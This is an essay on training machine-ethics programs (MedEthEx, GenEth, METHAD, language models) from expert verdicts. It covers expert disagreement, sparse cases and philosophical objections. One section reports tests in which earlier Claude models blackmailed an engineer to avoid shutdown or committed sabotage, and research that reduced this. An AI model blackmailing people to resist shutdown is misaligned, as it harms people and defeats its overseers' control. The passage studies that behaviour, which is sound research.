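In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. The pause did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who considered themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible. This is a particular worry for GenEth because its ethicist enters cases one after another. An early case may influence the verdict on a later one, and the program will treat both verdicts as equally reliable. Shuffling the cases for each judge would at least prevent the order from biasing all the judges in the same direction.

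### What the disagreement is about

Anderson and Anderson point out that ethicists who reach different verdicts may see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or give them different weights. A list of verdicts doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement. The five experts above could have split over a harm of 4 points even if they all gave autonomy the same weight, if some thought the harm was 3 points and others 5.

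Disagreements about facts and degrees are, in principle, the easiest to settle. Two doctors who differ over how likely an artery is to burst can look for better data. But differences over facts explain little of the disagreement in the everyday dilemmas. The annotators almost always agreed on which option was better for the person the dilemma described (kappa 0.92) but still disagreed about what to do, and reading about the consequences hardly brought their decisions closer together.

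In medicine, experts disagree more about the scoring itself. When eight physicians scored the options in Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, two physicians scoring the same option gave it the same score on a principle only 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the option promoted or violated the principle and the other thought it had no effect, so they seldom scored an option in opposite directions.

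This makes the weights that Chandak and colleagues estimated for each physician harder to interpret, because the calculation uses the same scores for everyone. If a physician who thinks that holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily raises no question of justice recommends it, her estimated weight for justice will be low, even if she cares about justice a great deal. Asking experts to score each case as well as decide it would help to distinguish those who give justice little weight from those who don't think it is at stake.

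Sometimes people disagree about whether a duty counts at all. The other case in Stiggelbout and colleagues' survey concerned an unconscious 83-year-old man in intensive care, whose family wanted treatment to continue while another patient waited for a bed. One of the views respondents ranked was that doctors should consider only the man already in the bed and not compare the two patients. It was in the top two for 49% of the bioethicists but only 22% of the decision scientists. People who hold this view exclude the waiting patient's claim from the decision altogether, so their answer would be the same however great that patient's need.

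The psychiatrists' disagreement seems to be partly of this kind. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach, and these approaches led them to rate the same answers differently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* concludes that their differences were not errors, and that adding raters would not remove them.

A dispute about weights is narrower than either of these. It arises when people agree on which duties are involved and how strongly, but still choose differently. The disagreement over the man with the damaged artery may partly be an example, since both groups ranked the conflict between the surgeon's wish to do good and the patient's autonomy among the main problems. But a method that fits weights to verdicts will represent every kind of disagreement as a difference in weights, because it can adjust nothing else.

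### Five experts, split three to two

When the refusal puts 4 points of harm at stake, three of the five experts would accept it and two would try again. Researchers who want to train a program can handle this disagreement in several ways.

Anderson and Anderson would leave out contested cases. They hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, but that a program like theirs can still show people what the disagreement is about. This policy is sensible for a care robot that can call a nurse, but it excludes the cases that would show where the balance between the duties lies. The program also needs a way to recognise contested cases, which a learned rule does not provide. GenEth, for example, answered all 28 questions in the Ethical Turing Test, including the 11 on which the ethicists were divided.

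When their sources gave no answer, METHAD's developers instead predicted what a committee would most likely decide. Here they would presumably predict a decision to accept. Researchers could check such predictions against real committees, but if most committees gave too little weight to children's wishes, METHAD would learn to do the same.

*Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* considers an ethicist whose own view is not widely shared. The ethicist can give the doctor that view, the common view, or both and let the doctor choose. A program trained on predictions can give only the common view.

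The simplest solution is to take the majority verdict, as Shafiei and colleagues did for their 100 dilemmas, but this treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous verdict. If each of the five experts gave their usual answer 86% of the time, as people in the kidney study did, a three-to-two majority would reverse in about 28% of repeat surveys.

In this example, the majority always agrees with the middle expert, who accepts refusals until the harm exceeds 4 points. The program would learn that expert's weight, and the other four would have no further influence. With more duties, majority verdicts may not fit any set of weights. Suppose one treatment is best for avoiding harm, another for doing good and a third for respecting autonomy, each by the same margin. If three experts rank the duties harm–good–autonomy, good–autonomy–harm and autonomy–harm–good, a majority prefers the first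 treatment to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The majority's verdicts contradict each other even though each expert is consistent.

A reward model fitted to a three-to-two split among experts would preserve the 60% preference by scoring the majority's answer about 0.4 points higher. But training the language model on those scores can still lose the minority's view, much as the kidney algorithm did.

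Such a loss matters more for a program than for a single doctor. If the five experts saw patients separately, two patients in five would meet a doctor who tried again to persuade them, and any patient could ask for a second opinion. Patients who all consult the same model would always get the same side of the argument. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models with different priorities, and the 12 they tested varied about as much as the physicians. They add that someone would still have to make moral decisions about which models to use and how to combine their advice.

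Another option is to fit a separate set of weights to each judge. This would recover all five experts' tipping points, at least roughly, and show that the experts differ only about autonomy. But it requires many verdicts from every judge. Chandak and colleagues had 50 verdicts from each of the 25 physicians, and could statistically distinguish the weights of only 11 of them from equal weights.

Boerstler and colleagues' results show how uncertain such individual models are. They fitted a linear model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 83% of the pairs on average, and models of different people on 78%. The gap between these figures understates how much more people differ from others than from themselves, because the models of different people used the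 answers from all sessions and were therefore less noisy. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated judges who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of the same judge from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of the pairs. More than half of the apparent change from one session to the next may therefore come from fitting a model to too few answers.

Even five perfect models would not settle what the doctor should do about the patient. Someone would still have to decide whose weights to use or how to combine them, and averaging can produce a position that nobody holds. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 5 out of 5 because it takes a suicidal person seriously, and another rates it 1 because it delays calling for help, the average of 3 would mark the answer as mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thinks it is.

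The last option is to keep the whole distribution of verdicts and train the program to predict, for example, that 60% of experts would accept. Chandak and colleagues call a model that reproduces the spread of opinion in a group *distributionally* pluralistic. The models they tested rarely changed their recommendations, and were no more likely to change them where the physicians were more divided. The Andersons once considered something similar for GenEth, in which the size of the majority behind a training case would determine the program's certainty about the resulting clause.

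Keeping the distribution loses the least information, but five experts are too few to estimate it. A split of three to two is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all experts favouring acceptance. The program must also still choose an action. If it accepts 60% of such refusals at random, two patients in identical situations can get different treatment by luck. If it always follows the larger group, it is using majority rule again. An adviser such as MedEthEx can do better by telling the nurse that experts are divided and why, and leaving the decision to her.

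## Few cases, and what happens on new ones

Expert disagreement keeps the number of usable cases small, because a verdict that other experts reject makes poor training data. MedEthEx learned from 4 cases, the driving principle came from 6, and METHAD had 69. MoReBench has 1,000 dilemmas. Whether any of these numbers is enough depends on how many different conflicts a program may have to handle and how much its designers assume before training it.

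### How the number of combinations grows

With scores from −2 to +2, each extra duty multiplies the number of combinations by nine. A finer scale raises the multiplier.

| Duties | Three degrees (−1 to +1) | Five degrees (−2 to +2) | Nine degrees (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 729 | 4,913 |
| 4 | 625 | 6,561 | 83,521 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59,049 | 1,419,857 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 4,782,969 | 410,338,673 |

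Many of these combinations don't need a separate verdict. Swapping the two actions only reverses the signs, so one verdict settles both versions. When one action is at least as good on every duty, the duties don't conflict. Three duties with five degrees each still leave 240 hard cases. Seven duties, as on Ross's list or in the Andersons' care robot, leave more than 2.3 million. METHAD has 20 inputs, which would describe 1,048,576 different patients even if each input had only two settings.

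A program can learn from a handful of verdicts only because its designers assume something about how duties combine. The nine MedEthEx cases in which the refusal is not fully autonomous have two possible answers each, so there are 512 ways to answer all nine. Assuming that doing better on a duty never counts against an action leaves only 20 of those ways, before any ethicist has given a verdict. The verdicts on the virus, chemotherapy and surgery cases then reduce the 20 to 3.

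A weighted sum assumes more than rule induction does. It has only two ratios to learn for three duties and six for seven, so it needs few verdicts. But its assumption was wrong for the four medical cases, at least on their original scale. Rule induction is more flexible, which also gives it more ways to be wrong where it has no cases to learn from.

### Two rules outside their training cases

The MedEthEx rule never favours both actions at once in its own 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues planned to find out whether it would also work in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. Applying the published clauses in both directions to all 729 possible triples of duty differences shows that they make each action preferable to the other in 151 triples, about one in five. (This count is not in the article, and it includes the triple in which the actions are equal on every duty.) In the other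 578, the rule favours exactly one action. It therefore always favours at least one action, even in cases on which the four verdicts have little bearing.

Suppose a patient would take either of two drugs. The first is 1 point better on nonmaleficence, the second is 3 points better on beneficence, and they are equal on autonomy. The first drug's differences are (+1, −3, 0), which satisfy the harm clause. The second drug's are (−1, +3, 0), which satisfy the large-benefit clause. Each drug therefore counts as preferable to the other, and the program's advice might depend on which one it tests first.

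The gap comes from the four training cases. In each one, either nonmaleficence and beneficence favour the same action or only one of them is involved, so the program learned how each compares with autonomy but not how they compare with each other.

The low-stakes clause even makes an action preferable when it is worse on every duty, by 1 point on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy. The rule contradicts itself on 75 comparisons, counting mirror images once and leaving out the case where the two actions are equal on every duty. In 15 of them, one action is worse on at least one duty and better on none. The designers could have prevented these 15 contradictions without an ethicist by giving the program such comparisons as negative examples from the start.

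The same problem arises in the dilemma for which the group built MedEthEx. In the fourth training case, the man with the facial growth refuses surgery that is simple and safe. If the surgery would also do him some harm, accepting his refusal would be 2 points better on nonmaleficence, 4 points worse on beneficence and 2 points better on autonomy, which satisfies the harm clause. For trying again, the differences would be reversed, which satisfies the large-benefit clause. The rule is consistent on its 18 cases partly because none of the treatments in them does any harm.

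The driving principle has five duties, but only five of the ten possible pairs conflict in its six training cases. In none of those cases does staying in the lane conflict with protecting people. That conflict would arise if a driver swerved out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car had to decide whether to take over and steer back.

| Action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm | Clause satisfied |
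|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over, stay in lane and hit the pedestrian | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | Lane (lane ≥ +1) |
| Leave the driver to swerve | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +4 | Harm (harm ≥ +1) |

Under the principle, keeping to the lane and hitting the pedestrian is preferable to swerving, but swerving is also preferable to hitting the pedestrian. By the same kind of count as for MedEthEx, this conflict occurs in 12,995 (71%) of the 18,225 combinations that the five scales allow. Drivers do swerve to avoid pedestrians, but many of the other combinations could never arise on a road, so the 71% is not an error rate.

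Anderson and Anderson reply that more cases would refine the principle. Anderson and colleagues say much the same about MedEthEx, which treats an untested range of cases as safe only until an expert gives a contrary verdict.

One new verdict resolves the conflict in the table, but how much else it fixes depends on how someone scores the case. Suppose the ethicist enters the swerving driver as above, with the verdict that the car should leave the driver alone. The earlier case of the driver weaving on a clear road has the same differences except on harm. The program can therefore tell the two apart only by adding a bound on harm to the lane clause, and the search stops at the first bound that works, which is −3.

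In the sixth training case, however, the danger to a pedestrian scored only +1 and −1, a difference of 2. With those scores, steering back into the pedestrian still satisfies the revised lane clause. If the ethicist had entered this milder version instead, the bound would have risen to −1 and covered both versions. Further cases refine the rule, but each one changes it only as much as that case requires.

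### METHAD and the patients who refused treatment

A program can search a set of clauses for contradictions without help from ethicists. METHAD gives one number for each case, so it has no such contradictions to find, and its mistakes appear only when somebody compares its recommendations with expert verdicts.

METHAD's developers found a serious error early on. Medical textbooks often use Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions to teach that a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment. Meier and colleagues report that in cases like these, METHAD's score for treating patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the answer the developers had given it. If that answer was 0.1, METHAD's score would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, a range mostly above its threshold for supporting treatment.

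Meier later explained why. Patients usually want treatments with large benefits and small risks, so in the vast majority of training cases the patient's wishes and medical interests agreed. Religious refusals were too rare to show the program which should take priority. The driving cases likewise don't show how to weigh staying in the lane against protecting people. The relative weight of two considerations can't be learned from a case in which they agree, so METHAD had far fewer than 69 useful cases for this question. Meier adds that ChatGPT, which has a completely different design, had trouble with the same kind of refusal in the caesarean case.

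The team added variations of its cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor and reports that this reduced the error, but gives no figure for the same cases afterwards. In the final tests, METHAD's recommendations on refusals differed from the given answers by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.23 overall, but that category includes other kinds of refusal.

The repair depends on the team already knowing the right answer. The team could recognise this error because textbooks and the law agree about refusals by competent patients. An equally large error on a contested question, such as how much a 15-year-old's refusal should count, might have looked like a reasonable opinion.

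The added variations also add no new verdicts from outside the team, but they change how much the old ones count. Suppose 3 of the 69 cases, or 4% of the training data, were religious refusals. Adding 12 variations of them would raise that share to 19%. The program would then give more weight to autonomy, even though nobody's moral view had changed. That weight depends partly on how many variations the programmers needed to get the answer they expected.

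Another assumption is that the correction affects only the cases it is meant for. METHAD uses the same connections for every kind of case, so strengthening the influence of the patient's wishes might also make it more likely to grant requests for futile treatment, already one of its weaker categories. Meier and colleagues do not give results by category from before the correction, so the side effects are unknown.

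Since the answer was already settled, the designers could have built it in. A first step could check whether a competent adult has refused the treatment, and the learned weights could handle everything else. The program would learn less, but nobody would mistake a rule the team already held for one the program had found in the cases. Meier and colleagues think the program would need hundreds of new cases to make robust recommendations about the rest.

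### Choosing the next case, and changing one fact at a time

If verdicts are scarce, it helps to choose carefully which ones to ask for. In *active learning*, the program proposes the case whose verdict it would learn the most from. GenEth has a limited version of this, a help system that suggests what type of case might further refine the principle, though Anderson and Anderson do not explain how it chooses.

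MedEthEx could have learned more from four verdicts if the cases had been chosen better. Its verdicts left two cases open because none of them concerned harm alone. Suppose the ethicist had judged a patient with some harm and no benefit at stake instead of the chemotherapy case, and had said that the doctor should try again. That verdict would have settled the chemotherapy case too, because the cancer patient has more to lose. Together with the antibiotic, virus and surgery verdicts, it would have settled all 18 cases without speculation. It would also have given the group evidence for its claim that harm counts for more than lost benefit.

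The gain is larger when a scale has many levels. Suppose there are eight levels of harm, and an expert accepts refusals up to one of them. Asking about the middle of the remaining range each time rules out about half the possibilities, so finding the tipping point takes at most four verdicts, compared with up to eight when trying every level.

But this method quickly narrows in on close cases, where experts disagree with each other and waver in their own judgments. A single wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half of the scale, and later questions do not correct the error. Asking several experts about each close case would help, but it would use up some of the verdicts the method had saved. Active learning also chooses only among cases that the existing duties can describe, so it cannot reveal that a duty is missing.

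Each of METHAD's variations changes one input, on the idea that if two patients differ in a single fact and deserve different treatment, that fact must be the reason.

The same change can matter in one case and not in another. The doctor should accept the virus patient's refusal whether it rests on false rumours or on a full understanding of his situation, so comparing the two versions seems to show that full autonomy is irrelevant. But if the cancer patient gains full understanding, the advice under the MedEthEx rule switches from trying again to accepting the refusal. A program would need variations of both cases to learn that autonomy matters more when more is at stake.

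Covering such interactions takes many cases. Changing each of METHAD's 20 inputs once in all 69 cases would produce 1,380 variations, and changing every pair of inputs would produce 13,110. No ethics committee will judge that many, so in practice the developers or another program must supply the answers.

Nobody can test a program by varying a fact that it has no input for. Meier and colleagues imagine METHAD without its question about how much a treatment might worsen the patient's life. It would then learn to recommend any treatment the patient wanted that added enough time, even if that meant a year of excruciating pain.

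### Dilemmas written or found by language models

Language models can now easily produce thousands of dilemmas, so cases are no longer scarce, but verdicts still are. To work around this, one 2026 study assigned the answers in advance, and another rewarded good arguments instead of right answers.

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, wanted to teach small language models a fixed priority between two values. They listed 20 settings, such as the workplace, health care and social media, and had GPT-4o write 200 dilemmas per setting for each of three pairs of values: honesty and justice, justice and autonomy, and autonomy and honesty. That made 4,000 dilemmas per pair. Every dilemma has two options, one for each value. Gemini 3 Flash then checked the dilemmas and proposed changes to 4,055 of the 12,000, including some in which the labels were wrong or an option did not fit its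 value.

The researchers chose a priority, such as honesty over justice, and counted the option that served it as correct, so no expert gave a verdict on any of the training dilemmas. Before training, two small Llama models often picked the first option. After training, they followed the assigned priority in more than 98% of new dilemmas generated by GPT-4o. They also did so more than 90% of the time on 60 dilemmas written by people, so they had not merely learned GPT-4o's phrasing.

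Agarwal and Choudhury then tried to reverse a priority without training the model again:

1. They subtracted the original model's parameters from the trained model's. The result, called a *task vector*, records every change that training made.
2. Simply reversing this vector produced garbage, because training had also taught the model to answer in the required format.
3. To isolate the format, they averaged the task vectors of two models with opposite priorities. The priorities roughly cancel out, and what the two models have in common remains.
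4. They removed this common part from the first vector, reversed what was left and added it to the original model, along with some of the common part.

In the larger of the two models, this worked almost as well as training on the opposite priority. The reversed model kept at least 97% of the accuracy, except on honesty and justice in Hindi, where it kept 85%.

A further experiment failed to combine learned priorities. If honesty comes before justice and justice before autonomy, honesty should come before autonomy. Combining the first two task vectors should produce that third priority, but the resulting models answered almost at random. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so the model had learned separate preferences without an overall order. If every pair of values needs its own 4,000 dilemmas, the 21 pairs among seven duties would need 84,000.

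A deeper limitation of the design is that honesty beats justice in all 4,000 dilemmas, however little honesty is at stake. Ross's example of the accident victims rules out this kind of strict ranking. To teach how much justice outweighs a given amount of honesty, the dilemmas would have to vary the stakes, and somebody would have to judge where the answer changes.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a language model to extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four classic works of literature and translate each into logical statements describing the situation and two duties. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then checked whether someone could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 candidates passed. The check formalises part of what makes a case hard. But it treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot express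 one outweighing the other, a limitation De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue about these dilemmas from the standpoint of five ethical theories. For each combination of dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them against each other in pairs. Training made the model more likely to write the kinds of argument that won. The training used no verdicts on the dilemmas from experts or anyone else.

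| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whichever person is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's way of framing the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent without judging any better. This kind of consistency is also easy to produce. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the changes of verdict to 2.1%, while its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29%. Similarly, removing the contradictions in the MedEthEx rule would not necessarily improve its verdicts, since a programmer could resolve each one by tossing a coin.

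The literary source seems to have mattered less than the reward. A version trained on machine-written dilemmas was about as consistent, but it sided with the storyteller 4.6 percentage points more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once, so that difference may not replicate.

### Whether moral training carries over in language models

Larger models offer a better test of generalization because people use them in situations that nobody planned for. In tests with fictional scenarios, some earlier Claude models did seriously wrong things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared ways to prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on three such tests after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

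| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the model more often explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

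In the training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave advice. In the tests, Claude faced the temptation itself and could act on it. Despite this difference, training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material. The model trained on advice also behaved best on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like situations improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on audits of other situations.

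Claude wrote the advice data by inventing users' problems, drafting answers and rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. No step required an expert's verdict on a case.

This is good evidence that moral training can carry over, but the tests involved blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which few ethicists would consider hard cases. A model can learn to avoid plain wrongs in unfamiliar settings without learning how to weigh a patient's choice against his life. The drop from 15% to 3% may be more useful here, since it came from adding reasons to much the same behaviour. MedEthEx and METHAD learned from verdicts without reasons. When experts have little time, asking them to explain ten verdicts might teach a model more than asking for twenty more without explanations.

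The text a model was trained on earlier also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on machine-written documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on an earlier study's documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. The bad examples affected the model in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The experiment concerned general good behaviour and did not use experts' verdicts on hard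 cases.

In December 2026, seven months after the advice experiment, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment and not a new experiment, but it comes from inside the company with the best-known success. It is compatible with that success, because one carefully rewritten set of advice can carry over to particular tests, as it did there, even though much other training apparently does not.

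A model's judgment can also shift when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories or pictures from psychological databases before moral questions, without training the models. A story might describe something pleasant, such as a picnic, or unpleasant, such as a foul smell. The questions were taken from existing collections whose answers came from annotators, crowd workers and Reddit users rather than a panel of ethicists.

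Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, an unpleasant story lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30% on average. The largest drop relative to a neutral story was a little over 10%, so much of the effect seems to come from adding any irrelevant text. MedEthEx avoids this problem because it has no input for irrelevant details such as a foul smell, but it also has no input for another patient's need for the same bed.

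Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, was affected less, and several of its shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. All the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

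## Whether learned weights are moral knowledge

A program that matched the experts on every new case would still be wrong wherever they were wrong. A program trained on the verdicts of Thomas Percival's colleagues in 1803 might have predicted exactly when doctors would lie to a patient, but most doctors today would reject its advice.

People can make three different claims for a learned rule or set of weights: that it predicts what experts will say; that it is justified, meaning that there is good reason to follow it; or that it is true and somebody knows it to be true. The trade-off behind the weights could be true, such as that preventing a serious harm matters more than accepting a poorly informed refusal. The number attached to a duty can't be true or false, because rescaling the autonomy scores in the medical cases changed the weight of autonomy from 5 to 13⅓ without changing any decision.

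METHAD's developers claim little more than that it predicts the committee decisions it imitates, since they do not regard those decisions as objectively correct. Developers who train a language model on experts' rubrics go further, at least in practice, because they use the experts' criteria to decide how the model should answer.

The Andersons make the strongest claim. In Philosophy Now, they write that their program found a principle that gives the correct answer in the 14 medical cases it had not seen. They believe the principle was implicit in ethicists' judgments but that nobody had stated it. They offer it as evidence that machine learning can "discover novel and useful principles in ethics". But part of the principle was not implicit in the four verdicts, since its advice on two of the 14 cases came from the search's preference for broad clauses. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*,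 a utilitarian critique of their work, also questions whether the system deserves credit for a discovery, given how the Andersons built it.

### Whether a pattern can be better than the opinions behind it

Ross thought that people know the general duties but have only opinions about how to weigh them. He compared knowledge of the duties to arithmetic. A child sees that two matches and two more make four, sees the same with balls, and eventually grasps that two and two always make four. A person likewise sees that keeping one promise is prima facie right, sees the same with another, and eventually grasps that this is true of promises in general. The examples lead to the insight, but once people have it they need no further evidence.

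Verdicts on conflicting duties never become certain in this way. Ross pointed out that nearly every act is right in one respect and wrong in another, whereas no mathematical figure has two characteristics that tend to give it opposite properties. An act also affects many people in ways that nobody can foresee. He concluded that anyone who does the right thing is partly lucky, although reflection makes doing it more likely.

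Ross may have drawn too sharp a line between the certainty of general duties and the uncertainty of verdicts on particular cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross, a teacher on the way to meet a student sees a child drowning. We can be as sure that the teacher should break the appointment as we are of any general duty. The entry also notes that Ross wavered over whether justice is a separate duty, which suggests that the general duties are less certain than he claimed. But the drowning child is an easy conflict, and easy conflicts reveal little about the relative weight of two duties.

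MedEthEx generalizes from verdicts on cases where duties conflict, and Ross considered such verdicts opinions. A pattern in many opinions can be more reliable than any one of them. If 25 ethicists each have a 70% chance of being right about a case, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, so pooling makes the result worse.

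Nobody knows which of these situations ethicists are in. A scientist can test opinions about nature against observation, but Ross held that "in ethics no such appeal is possible". For him, the convictions of thoughtful people are the data, and people can reject a conviction only because it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Ethicists who learned from the same textbooks may share mistakes. Ross even allowed that some of our strongest revulsions might be "relics of a bygone system of totems and fetishes". Everyone in a culture could share such an error, and averaging their verdicts would not remove it.

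MedEthEx's rule must fit every training verdict exactly, so it does not average them. The clause that settles all nine cases of full autonomy rests on the antibiotic verdict alone, and has no support if that verdict is wrong. A logit model fitted to many judges' verdicts can treat an odd one as noise, so it can be better grounded than a single opinion, but only as a guide to what the judges generally think.

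### Building on intuition

Some critics think experts' intuitions are the wrong starting point. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, accept that intuition may have a place in moral reasoning but insist that it "is not itself an argument". They point out that irrelevant details can sway it. They also find it odd to build machine ethics on human judgment when a main reason for wanting driverless cars is that human drivers make mistakes.

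The Andersons reply that ethicists have an expertise that comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim answer that professionals' intuitions are no better than other people's. They cite a review of whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, but acknowledge in a footnote that it does not test intuitions directly. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers support the point better.

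Hooker and Kim would derive rules by testing whether people's reasons are consistent. In their view, every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and reasons that justify it for one person must justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock its watches away, and he could no longer get away with it. The theft is wrong because his reasons would no longer apply if everyone acted on them.

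This rules out theft without asking for anyone's verdict, but someone still has to use judgment to describe the reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss. If his reason is that heavy traffic is making him late for his boss, the plan passes their test, because the situation is too rare for the city to crack down on it. If his reason is that it is important to be on time, the plan fails. They choose the broader description because he would presumably do the same when late to collect his children. That is a reasonable judgment about the driver, but it doesn't follow from logic. The example also persuades partly because readers already think he is doing wrong.

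They object more specifically to how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gained one point, autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to protect her, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

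This is a good argument against adding up scores, but the MedEthEx rule doesn't add them. None of its clauses allows an action to be more than 2 points worse on autonomy than the alternative. With Hooker and Kim's scores of +2 for respecting autonomy and −2 for violating it, the false testimony would be 4 points worse, so no number of shareholders could make it preferable.

### Exceptions that a utilitarian might reject

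*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* objects to the Andersons' moral theory, not their use of intuition. It argues that a machine may eventually have a single duty, to *satisfice* expected welfare, which means bringing about an outcome that is good enough, even if not the best possible. Welfare here means happiness, with everyone's counted equally.

The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows for "needed exceptions". According to the critique, this may beg the question. A moral theory should determine whether the exceptions people make in everyday life are justified, so nobody can treat those exceptions as facts the theory has to fit.

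The critique illustrates the alternative with HedonMed, an imaginary program that would start from the same expert judgments as the Andersons' robot and give similar advice at first. As it learned more about what makes people happy, it could drop any duty that no longer promoted happiness. It would usually respect a patient's refusal, because feeling in control is a large part of a good life, but on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous refusal.

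The critique also has a gap, because it assumes that only consequences make an act right, and Ross's promise examples are meant to cast doubt on that assumption. Utilitarians reply that breaking a promise also damages trust, so the totals for keeping and breaking it are never as close as 1,000 and 1,001. Ross answered that we can include this damage and still imagine a slightly higher total for breaking the promise. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anyone's general trust, yet Ross thought the duty to keep it would remain. This answer also relies on intuition, so it will not persuade a utilitarian who distrusts intuitions about promises.

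Expert opinion would also limit what HedonMed recommended, because HedonMed would withhold any answer that people found so inhumane that they would switch the system off. It would do so only to keep the experts' approval, not because their verdicts were evidence of what is right.

Even so, anyone who thinks a rule is justified because it fits the experts' verdicts is begging the question. A program trained on verdicts that make an exception for religious refusals will reproduce the exception, whether or not it is a good one. This critique does not undermine the claim that the program can predict experts' verdicts, and it offers no alternative to starting from them.

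### Whether a duty has a stable weight to learn

Dancy's objection is more radical than Ross's doubts about weighing. It rests on *holism* about reasons, the view that no consideration, not even a broken promise, has to count the same way in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that it is funny may be a reason to make it in one setting, a reason not to in another, and irrelevant in a third. If duties work this way, a weight learned from one set of cases may be too large or too small for another set, or even have the wrong sign.

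Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not *ultimate* reasons, the ones that explain why other reasons matter. He thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to an animal always counts against an action. This distinction helps explain why the driving principle failed. Staying in the lane matters mainly because leaving it can hurt people, so it no longer serves its purpose when the driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian. Preventing harm matters in both situations. A list of duties that mixes ultimate reasons with useful habits will therefore produce some unstable weights, even if Dancy is wrong about ultimate reasons.

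Other critics accept holism but deny that it rules out principles, because context may change the force of a reason in regular ways. On one reading of Kant, for example, someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only if the action is otherwise permissible. That principle makes the force of a reason depend on context, yet it can be stated in one sentence. The MedEthEx rule is similar, since the force of a large benefit depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Holism is thus a serious objection to giving each duty a single fixed weight, but a much weaker objection to using a set of clauses.

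Dancy replies that if principles of this kind did hold, they would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle. The dispute matters for a program because if a regularity holds only by accident, its success on past cases gives little reason to trust it on the next one. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue, by contrast, that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. If they are right, there is a pattern to learn wherever experts are reliable, though it may be much too complicated to learn from four verdicts.

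A related problem is how reasons combine. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized a common way of arguing from pairs of cases. James Rachels had compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, for the same reason, watches his cousin drown. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. This follows only if a factor that makes no difference in one pair makes none in any other. That would be true if moral factors added up, but they may multiply or cancel one another. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the everyday example of a team of mediocre footballers who work well together and beat a team of brilliant individuals.

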